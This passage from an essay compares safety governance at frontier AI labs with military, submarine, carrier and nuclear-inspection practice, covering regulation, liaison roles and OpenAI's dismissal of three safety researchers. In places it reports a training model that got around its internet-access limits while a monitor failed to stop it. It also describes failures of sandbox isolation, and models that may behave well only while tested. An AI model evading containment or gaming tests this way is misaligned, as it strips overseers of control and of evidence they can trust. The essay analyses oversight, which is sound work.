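Any of these protections can erode. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a loop in which fixing problems makes people complacent, complacency leads to cuts in safety work, and the lack of an immediate accident seems to justify more cuts. They suggest that standards enforced from outside could interrupt it. Governments have begun to set rules for how frontier developers manage risk internally, though most let companies choose their own organisational structure.

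The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must divide responsibility in a way that clearly resembles the three lines of defence, by defining who oversees these risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks whether it is adequate.

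A company may assign these responsibilities to suit its own structure, but the code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. In this arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for those risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also be responsible for research or product development. An internal or external auditor may provide the assurance.

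This rule comes closer than any of the others to requiring separation, but a company can comply in another way. It applies to executives, so evaluators could still work inside engineering teams. A lab that puts safety under its head of research would have to give the monitoring role to another executive to follow the presumed arrangement. Under the code, companies should also give staff who assess systemic risks enough independence to judge them without bias.

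California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure the framework is carried out. The act doesn't specify whom safety staff should report to, so a lab could describe an independent team, an embedded one or a mixture.

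The same act protects employees from retaliation for reporting certain dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. These protections provide some independence whether or not the employees work inside engineering teams, but they are meant for serious cases and won't help an evaluator who gets a slightly worse performance review for being difficult.

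Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. This adds an outside check but does not settle where a company's own safety staff belong. Schuett warned that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time. He recommended using outside auditors alongside internal ones, who can monitor the company between audits.

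## How do frontier labs differ from the military and other hierarchical institutions?

Armed forces have long faced the problem that the hybrid arrangement tries to solve. A commander needs planners, engineers and lawyers close by, but those specialists must sometimes tell the commander that a plan is unworkable, unsafe or unlawful. Some critics want AI labs to copy the discipline of nuclear plants and airports, which face a similar problem, but this would help only if labs share the conditions that make that discipline work.

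The table compares armed forces with frontier labs on seven features. Most public evidence about daily life inside frontier labs is about OpenAI, so other labs may differ.

| Feature | Armed forces, mainly American | Frontier labs, mainly OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unity of command | One commander answers for each mission | The chief executive decides on releases, but researchers start many projects themselves |
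| Written doctrine | Manuals and standard procedures, many of them based on past accidents | Published safety frameworks, with unwritten norms for much of the daily work |
| Tours of duty | Fixed, often two or three years | None; people move when a project needs them |
| Career control | Promotion boards and regular written reports | Managers and executives, who can dismiss people abruptly |
| Right to quit | Limited by contracts and service obligations | Almost unlimited, and rivals are hiring |
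| Speed of reorganisation | Often years; some changes need a law | Days or weeks |
| Who may halt an operation | Depends on the operation; on a carrier's flight deck, anyone | The chief executive for a release; staff who answer security alerts for some training runs |

Frontier labs differ from the military and other hierarchical institutions most in how easily people can leave and how fast leaders can reorganise. A researcher can join a rival lab within weeks, while a sailor cannot resign halfway through a deployment. They differ less in how much they rely on orders than people often assume, because naval crews settle much of their daily work without them.

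### Bottom-up work at OpenAI

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen (2025) describes his time of about a year at the company, where he was an engineer and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. When he arrived in May 2024 and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there was none, although the company had one by the time he wrote.

Researchers at OpenAI acted as "mini-executives" who chose their own problems. Small groups built things without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two joined the next day. The company merged two teams for the project, and the combined team built the product in seven weeks.

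This makes sense for research, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, but it suits safety work less well. French-Owen wrote that a problem people considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get worked on. Checking that a sandbox is still sealed probably falls into that category. He also saw about half a dozen software libraries doing similar jobs, because each team usually made its own decisions. A safety team that adds monitoring to one of them could easily miss the others.

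French-Owen thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assume. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. His account covers his year as an engineer on the product side, before the attacks and reorganisations of 2026. He warned that teams differed greatly.

### What staff can force a lab to do

Lab employees can put pressure on their leaders by threatening to resign together, which would be a crime in an armed force. OpenAI employees made this threat after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. *Sidebar* (2026), a blog's timeline, credits his return to the threat and to pressure from investors. Press reports at the time said that more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed the letter making the threat and that Microsoft had offered them jobs.

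The threat worked because nearly all the staff joined it and had somewhere else to work. But it helped a chief executive defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him. *Sidebar* describes the board as acting on safety concerns, while the board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. On either account, the threat weakened a check on management. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving, so their interests differed from the public's.

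In a more recent letter, staff favored caution. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition about the speed of AI development. That would be about 13% of the 3,000 people French-Owen counted in 2025, and probably a smaller share of the company in 2026. No public evidence shows how far the petition influenced OpenAI's leaders, who were also under pressure from governments and the press.

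Lab employees can resign in public. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who did so in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter about pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, so not every such protest concerns catastrophic risk.

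A public resignation attracts attention once, but the lab loses the person who understood the problem. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* joked in July 2026 that a head of safety there "is pretty much always leaving". The Navy also replaces people constantly, but it knows in advance when they will leave and can train their successors.

Staff who stay have much less protection. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They complained that conduct the company had treated as normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, says he checked with his managers and discussed his outside work with executives and board members. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified, but the dispute shows that relying on unwritten norms is risky, because informal approval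 is hard to prove afterwards.

### How militaries attach specialists to commanders

In the nineteenth century, Prussia and then Germany built a small corps of general staff officers to plan operations. These officers alternated between staff work and service with troops. An officer might serve on the central staff in Berlin, command a company or battalion, and then join the staff of a division. Officers who expected to lead troops again had a strong reason to write orders that troops could carry out.

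A German commander's chief of staff advised him daily and shared some responsibility for his decisions, but also had a separate channel to the general staff in Berlin. The hybrid would similarly give an embedded evaluator both close daily contact and a second professional line.

Rotating general staff officers through the army spread their knowledge, but it probably spread their blind spots too, and it did not protect Germany from errors that the whole corps shared. The general staff's plan for 1914 relied on optimistic assumptions about how fast an army could march and how well it could be supplied, and the plan failed within about six weeks.

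The United States changed its military promotion rules for a similar purpose. In the 1980s, officers often thought a post outside their own service would hurt their careers, so the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had trouble getting their best people to work together. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 generally required officers to serve in a joint post, one that involves several services, before becoming a general or admiral, though the defence secretary can waive this requirement.

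The act also set a goal that officers on the Joint Staff be promoted at least as often as those on their own service's headquarters staff. Otherwise, a service could send its weaker officers to joint posts and keep the best for itself. If a lab moved people into safety work without protecting their promotions, engineering managers would be tempted to do the same.

Liaison officers solve the narrower problem of sharing information between units. A commander sends one to another unit's headquarters to explain the commander's plans, report back on the host's plans and correct misunderstandings. The officer still answers to the commander who sent them and doesn't give orders to the host. The arrangement doesn't determine which unit gets its way when the two disagree.

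Military lawyers have stronger protection. Legal advisers serve on American commanders' staffs and take part in daily planning. The Uniform Code of Military Justice allows them to communicate directly about military justice with the lawyer at a higher headquarters or with their service's most senior lawyer. A separate federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice these lawyers give commanders.

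A military commander can usually still reject a lawyer's advice, but knows that another lawyer may hear of it and that the law may punish an unlawful order. Evaluators at AI labs lack both forms of support, since they have no licensing body and ignoring them is rarely illegal. Even senior military lawyers have limited protection. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

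### Submarine safety after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The submarine should have been able to blow water out of its ballast tanks and rise, but ice probably blocked the pipes. The exact cause remains unknown.

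The Navy had been warned about Thresher's pipe joints. At the submarine's last shipyard visit, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, and 14% fell below standard. At that rate, more than 400 could have been faulty. But the yard inspected the joints on the condition that this would not delay the vessel. The scientist who was told that an AI product would ship in three months whatever the ethics review found faced much the same condition.

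The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the loss. Its headquarters now divides the work among three groups, each organisationally independent of the others:

- Programme managers run the building and maintenance of submarines. They answer for cost, schedule and performance, and for following the safety rules.
- Technical authorities are engineers whom the Navy formally appoints to make decisions in a particular subject. They set the standards and decide whether to accept work that departs from them.
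- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages the programme and audits the organisations that do the work.

Suppose a part fails an inspection a week before a submarine is due to sail. The programme manager may badly want to sail on time but cannot waive the standard. A technical authority must judge the risk and approve or refuse an exception. The official who certifies the submarine for sea trials must then confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent until it is resolved.

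The Navy also requires records, such as test results and signed forms for each weld, before it certifies any work, however skilled the person who did it. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. The programme covers only keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface, while other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, but it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the programme would probably not have prevented the loss.

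MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful". The before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates its effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Two later accidents offer some further evidence that the programme works, since the submarines San Francisco, in 2005, and Connecticut, in 2021, each hit an undersea mountain and made it back to the surface.

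It is harder to say how much of this success came from keeping the three groups apart. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. For most of the early period, the Navy relied on standards, records and audits without an independent safety office. Around the time the office opened, a senior review found complacency after years of success, and found that people were treating standards as goals instead of requirements. The new office's audits helped expose these problems, which is modest evidence that independence was useful.

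Records can also be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines admitted that she had falsified test results for decades. None of the three separate groups at headquarters had caught her, because they all relied on the same paperwork.

The Navy's nuclear reactor programme, by contrast, makes the engineers who design and run its reactors responsible for safety themselves. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the programme's director, described this as keeping safety "in the mainstream" in testimony republished by SpaceRef. Major decisions need the agreement of the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, personally chose every member of its headquarters staff and every officer it accepted.

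The US Navy has run separate safety offices alongside integrated safety engineering, and is proud of both. The two approaches share strict technical standards, people who know the subject deeply, and a long record of consistent leadership. These may matter more than whether the safety staff have their own office. A lab that cites Rickover's programme to justify merging safety with research would also need to match his selectivity in choosing staff and his requirement that technical managers agree.

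### How authority moves on an aircraft carrier

The best-known research on military organisations conflicts with the idea that they are safe because everyone obeys orders. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied American aircraft carriers in port and at sea, following the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise under four captains. Each ship had a steep hierarchy on paper, and the researchers expected a constant series of formal orders.

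In flight operations, by contrast, officers from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, in person and by telephone. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when the officers could not agree, which was rare. On the flight deck, events could move too fast for anyone to ask a superior. Even the most junior person had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish people for being wrong and often publicly praised those who were right.

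One senior officer described these ways of working as "overlays" on the formal hierarchy. An officer could move between several roles in a day, depending on the task. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's summary of the research group's wider work (APSF, 2003) likewise reports that decisions move down to the lowest level able to carry them out.

Rank still helped, because people who knew their place in the hierarchy and how promotion worked had less reason to compete over information. Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw anyone hoard it. Some sailors belonged to a squadron, which evaluated them, but worked each day for another unit, such as aircraft maintenance. This arrangement resembles the hybrid proposed for evaluators in a lab. It seems to have worked for the sailors, whose two superiors wanted the same result.

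Carriers also have independent backups. A landing aircraft catches a cable connected to braking engines below deck, and crews must set each of the four engines for the arriving aircraft. A setting that is too high can tear the hook off the aircraft. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, while as many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship may listen for a mistake. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million individual settings, and there was no record of a setting error causing the loss of an aircraft.

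The crews achieved this even though many of their members were new. A carrier replaced nearly its whole crew every 40 months and half its officers each year. OpenAI had an even larger share of newcomers in mid-2025, when French-Owen was among its longest-serving 30% of staff after about a year. The Navy copes because long-serving petty officers pass on what they know, many officers have served on other carriers, and everyone trains constantly. A lab growing this fast has few such veterans. It can hire from rivals, but those recruits have learned different systems and may not be free to discuss them.

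Carrier crews also face pressure to perform before they are ready. On one ship, the Navy cut training before deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is slow to admit it is not ready. A strong safety culture evidently does not remove the kind of pressure that labs face before a launch.

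The study is good evidence that a strict hierarchy can give junior staff real authority, but weaker evidence that this authority is why carriers lose few aircraft. Its researchers were guests of the Navy, called their findings preliminary, and did not compare safe carriers with less safe ones. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book in the same field, notes that the early research looked at units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole ship.

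### Should labs run like nuclear plants or airports?

David Robinson made the most detailed recent case for copying such institutions. During his three and a half years at OpenAI, he led transparency work on the safety team for a time, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, and led the drafting of the company's current *Preparedness Framework*. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in The Atlantic.

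A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and fixes it. In his view, this worked for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world, because failures do more harm as systems become more capable, and the worst failure may leave no chance to try again.

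David Robinson proposed "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a tired airport mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Other checks should catch the mistake before the flight becomes dangerous. Robinson thought labs did not yet have such protection.

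A recent failure at OpenAI supports him. OpenAI reported that a model in training got around limits on its internet access. A monitor alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as intended. Part of a second layer of protection did not work.

Robinson mainly criticized the labs' culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he blamed a habit of waiting for problems to appear, and an extreme confidence that had served successful people well until now. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that he did not consider new rules and laws enough on their own. He told NPR that government could still help by making redundancy an expectation. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that he admitted he is still working out how to put the change into practice.

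OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". OpenAI also said it does not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary.

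The company has some evidence for that last claim, because it had just shelved a planned release after the model failed its safety tests. Its other measures would add layers of protection, which is part of what Robinson wants. But the response, as the press reported it, does not address his complaint that the company rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little time for planning. Even if the company adds monitors, the people who check that they work could still be rushed.

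Robinson's comparison also has a weakness, which is that two barriers, like two reviewers with the same training, can fail for the same reason. If each of two barriers around a model fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one in ten failures of the first barrier has a cause that also defeats the second, both fail about once in 900. Unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, a model with strong hacking skills may look for ways past its barriers, and the same skill could defeat several of them. Robinson recognised a version of this problem when he told NPR that models might become better at escaping sandboxes than people are at building them.

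Nuclear and aviation safety also came partly from trial and error. Engineers learned from accidents that killed people, and regulators turned the lessons into rules. Carrier crews also learned from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's flight manuals as a "book of historical errors" that warns against actions known to end badly but gives little guidance on how to do the job well. If Robinson is right that a lab may not survive its worst mistake, the lab has to copy the results of this trial and error without going through it.

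### Which devices would work in a lab

Airlines and nuclear plants use technology that changes slowly, know most of the ways it can fail, and answer to outside regulators who can ground or close them. The Navy largely polices itself, with oversight from Congress, but its people cannot easily leave and it has decades of experience with each type of machine. Frontier labs mostly lack these conditions. They train new models every few months and discover some of the models' abilities afterwards. An organizational practice that depends on these conditions will probably be much less useful in a lab.

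The right of junior staff to stop an operation should carry over best to AI labs. It can work without a complete theory of how a model can fail, as long as someone notices something odd and does not fear punishment for acting on it. OpenAI's rule that staff pause suspicious activity if they can't explain it within 30 minutes already resembles the practice on a flight deck. However, a flight deck can usually resume operations soon after a false alarm, whereas stopping a large training run may waste expensive computing time. Labs would need ways to pause and resume a run without wasting much of that time, or people will hesitate to use the right.

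Separating programme managers from technical authorities, as submarine programmes do, could work in AI labs for a few well-defined protections. Watertightness is a narrow property that engineers can test. The nearest equivalents in a lab are whether a sandbox is sealed, which credentials an agent can use, and whether a monitor can switch a model off. A technical authority outside the launch team could set standards for these and refuse to let a run start without recent test results. The isolation of the test environment failed in both the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents.

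A technical authority would find it much harder to certify that a model is aligned than to certify that a pipe is sound. A pipe does not behave differently during a pressure test, but Robinson warned that the latest models may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, Engadget reports. No standard yet defines how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so a signed certificate could create false confidence. Labs would do better to record what they tested and what remains uncertain.

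Career rules transfer less easily to labs because they depend on people staying with one employer for a long time. Joint duty works on American officers partly because only the military can give them the promotion they want. A capability researcher who dislikes a compulsory year in safety can take a job at another lab. Pay that vests over several years, or an agreement among labs to value safety experience, might strengthen the incentive, but neither would keep people in their jobs as effectively as a military commission does.

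Lab staff are freer to leave than military officers, and this gives them some protection when they object. A safety researcher with job offers elsewhere can refuse an order without risking a whole career, and can warn the public afterwards, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. This helps most when the researcher is well known and rivals are hiring. It does little for someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on the job. A lab that wants to hear objections before people resign would have to protect the objectors who stay, as the Navy does on a flight deck.

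## How do liaison roles and rotation work, and what do they achieve?

A lab can keep safety and policy staff in their own departments and still connect them to the engineers' work through liaison roles and rotation. A liaison carries information and requests between two groups and tells each what the other believes. In a rotation, a person joins another group for a planned, limited time, learns its work by doing it, and then returns to their own group.

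Nobody has published a measurement of liaison roles or rotation in a frontier lab. The most useful evidence comes from organisation theory, software security and nuclear inspection, and from a dispute at OpenAI over what a liaison may say.

### Galbraith's ladder of lateral links

In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith explained why companies need lateral links between departments. When work is predictable, people can follow rules and plans and refer the occasional exception to a manager. As work becomes less predictable, exceptions multiply until managers cannot keep up. Lateral links let people in different departments settle exceptions among themselves, close to where the information is.

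Galbraith described seven links, from the simplest to the most elaborate. The examples below apply them to a lab.

| Link | Example in a lab | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | An evaluator asks an engineer whether a snapshot has changed | Interruptions; it works only if the evaluator knows whom to ask |
| Liaison role | A safety engineer spends half of each week with the training team | Part or all of a skilled person's time |
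| Task force | Six people from training, security and policy redesign a sandbox over two months | Time away from their usual work |
| Permanent team | Training, security and policy staff meet every week about new models | Meetings with no end date |
| Integrating role | A full-time coordinator leads the permanent team without authority over its members | A senior salary, for someone whom people can ignore |
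| Managerial linking role | The coordinator also approves part of the budget | Slower decisions and arguments about who is in charge |
| Matrix reporting | Evaluators answer to the head of training and the head of safety | Two managers for each person, whose conflicts end up with executives |

Galbraith advised companies to use only as many of these links as their uncertainty requires. The links that take more resources supplement the simpler ones, so a lab with matrix reporting still needs evaluators who message engineers.

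A liaison may not save any working time. If 20 evaluators each ask the training team two questions a week, and each answer takes an engineer 20 minutes, the engineers spend about 13 hours a week answering. A liaison who could answer three-quarters of the questions would save them about 10 hours, but would spend 20 hours a week doing the job. The post is therefore worthwhile mainly if the liaison notices things that nobody had thought to ask about.

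Galbraith argued that a company that neither reduces its need for information nor improves its ability to handle it will lower its standards, for example by missing deadlines or going over budget. In a lab with a fixed launch date, testing is probably among the first things to be cut back.

### What a liaison needs

A liaison needs access to the people on both sides as well as to their documents. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised OpenAI's pilot for outside assessors, gave NPR a reason for interviewing employees: "They help you find your blind spots." The same reason applies to a liaison inside the company. A liaison who receives only the engineers' launch document will pass on a summary that the safety team could have read for itself. But a liaison who spends every day with the engineers will gradually lose track of the safety team's concerns.

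Liaisons also need enough technical knowledge to recognise what matters. For example, a liaison who heard at a training meeting about GPT-4o's reward based on user ratings would have taken it for a routine improvement unless they knew that it could encourage flattery.

In their study of ten firms, Lawrence and Lorsch also looked at the people who coordinated the departments. In the more successful firms, these coordinators had influence mainly because colleagues respected their knowledge, and less because of their formal rank. Their outlook lay between those of the departments they connected.

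Some of a liaison's authority should still be in writing, because teams tend to cooperate less shortly before a launch. A liaison needs the right to attend certain meetings, to get an answer within a set time, and to take an unanswered question to a named executive, but not the right to stop a training run. A rule might give an engineering lead two working days to reply. Without such a rule, the liaison is in the same position as the ethics staff at technology companies who had to befriend product teams to find out what they were building.

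Finally, a liaison needs to know what they may disclose, to whom and through which channels. Unlike most employees, a liaison who stays silent when unsure is failing at the job.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anything an external liaison like him shares leaves the company, so the stakes are higher than for a liaison between two departments, but an internal liaison can also hear things that colleagues are not cleared to know.

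OpenAI has given only a general explanation for dismissing the three researchers. It said that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but did not specify them or link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR.

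Korbak did make that link in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

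By contrast, Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so its reason for dismissing her is unclear.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened beforehand. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages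 on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt and suspected he was the leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and all three former employees deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Greenblatt had two connections with OpenAI that summer. METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak discussed the work with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal for labs to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and that he shared a similar proposal of his own after removing company secrets.

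An employee could therefore have had permission to tell Greenblatt one thing but not another, or to tell him something on Slack but not on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, although this was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are considered basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Because the messages disappeared, the company could not check everything its staff had said, and the staff could not use the messages to clear themselves.

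Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have found serious breaches that it cannot describe for legal reasons or out of fairness to those involved. But OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its rules for the METR investigation during the investigation itself. OpenAI could help settle this point by publishing the rules in force that summer.

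The dismissals may also discourage other liaisons. The three researchers report fear among their former colleagues. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company, but fear would be a reasonable reaction for employees who do not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal. The thezvi newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* argues that clear and good rules for working with outside safety organisations would be an important early test of whether OpenAI wants such work to continue. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which include such rules, but saying so required little of the company.

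### Clear rules on disclosure

Anthropic announced a more definite arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

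Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category. The exclusions NDTV lists are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. An engineer who gets a question from METR can therefore check a short list of exceptions instead of asking for permission. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

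Such a rule protects the employee, but it also limits what outsiders learn. The dispute at OpenAI was partly about designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Under Anthropic's rule, an employee would know not to share these designs, and METR might not hear about a change that mattered to its assessment. NDTV reports that labs and evaluators often argue over this kind of information because it can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

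OpenAI published its own terms in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which has sections on employee discussions, dispute resolution and publication. The terms limit whom Apollo Research's assessors may talk to without involving OpenAI. They are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR but reasonably clear. Under them, someone in Korbak's position would have known to ask first, but they would also have prevented many of the unplanned conversations in which an outsider learns something new.

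A lab could put the rules for a liaison between departments on a single page. Suppose an evaluator asks why a monitor missed some suspicious activity. The liaison may share the monitor's settings and the records of that run without approval. If the answer involves an unreleased design, the liaison asks a named research manager, who has one working day to agree, refuse or offer a summary. The exchange takes place on a company system that keeps messages. If the liaison makes a mistake in good faith and reports it promptly, the lab corrects it without punishing them. Sailors who halt flights on an aircraft carrier have similar protection.

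### Security champions

Many software companies use a liaison called a security champion, usually a developer who stays in a product team but spends some hours each week on security. The champion spots risky changes, answers colleagues' simpler questions and brings the harder ones to the central security team.

The best-known data on security champions come from the Building Security In Maturity Model, a survey that has recorded large companies' software security practices since 2009. Firms with champions have tended to score higher than firms without them. But the score is the number of security activities a company carries out, so a higher score does not show that its software has fewer flaws. A company that cares about security is also more likely to appoint champions and to carry out the other activities in the survey.

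Champions can also end up passing information from security managers to staff but not back. Ingolf Becker, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse argued in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017) that companies tend to treat champions as local representatives of official policy. Security managers often know how work is supposed to be done but not how people actually do it. Champions can help them fix a rule by reporting where it is ambiguous or gets in the way, but not if they only repeat it.

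The main attraction for a lab is that champions take little staff time. If ten engineering teams each have a champion who spends 10% of their time on safety, the lab gives up the equivalent of one full-time engineer. Embedding an evaluator in each team would take ten people. But the engineering manager still controls the champion's pay and promotion, so champions are poor judges of whether a model is ready for release, though they are a good source of early warnings. The 10% is also easy to cut when a deadline approaches.

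### Time limits for nuclear inspectors

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work at the plant every day but are employed by the NRC. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

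The NRC has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant to prevent capture. An inspector who stays for many years may make friends among the staff or grow used to a fault that a newcomer would question. When the inspector leaves, the NRC loses some detailed knowledge of that plant and has to train a replacement. Because the limit applies at every plant, researchers can't compare inspectors with and without it to measure how much capture it prevents.

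Independent inspectors who work on site can still miss a hazard if they lack the technical knowledge to recognise it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure there. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2004 that resident inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid and of air filters clogged with them. The inspectors did not realise that these could be signs of a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to other NRC staff.

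A lab would need a much shorter limit than seven years, since ChatGPT is only about four years old. Models change every few months, so a limit of one or two years would give an embedded evaluator time to follow several training runs. A lab could also have the old and new evaluators overlap for a month so that the old one can pass on some of the unwritten knowledge.

### What labs have done

A few lab practices look like rotation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has had one-year terms since 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the terms apply to the group's leadership and balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". A term limit can keep one person from dominating the committee, but it is not rotation in the sense used here, because a member can serve a year without working in another group.

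Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up running OpenAI's Preparedness team for hands-on work in 2025 and called himself an intern. He had first become a manager in 2009, and wrote that it had been 11 years since he last contributed code. That gap shows how far a safety leader's practical knowledge can fall behind. His move was a transfer rather than a rotation, because OpenAI announced no date for his return to safety work and its spokesperson said only that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity".

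Anthropic's move of roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026 was much larger. The engineers already knew the products they were moved to protect. The move would count as rotation only if they were due to return, and Anthropic has announced no such plan. None of the three cases therefore clearly meets the definition.

Safety researchers also move between labs and the organisations that check them. Korbak and colleagues write that Korbak had worked at Anthropic, that Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Such moves spread knowledge and build trust, but can make an assessor reluctant to offend a possible employer. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

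### How much a rotation scheme could achieve

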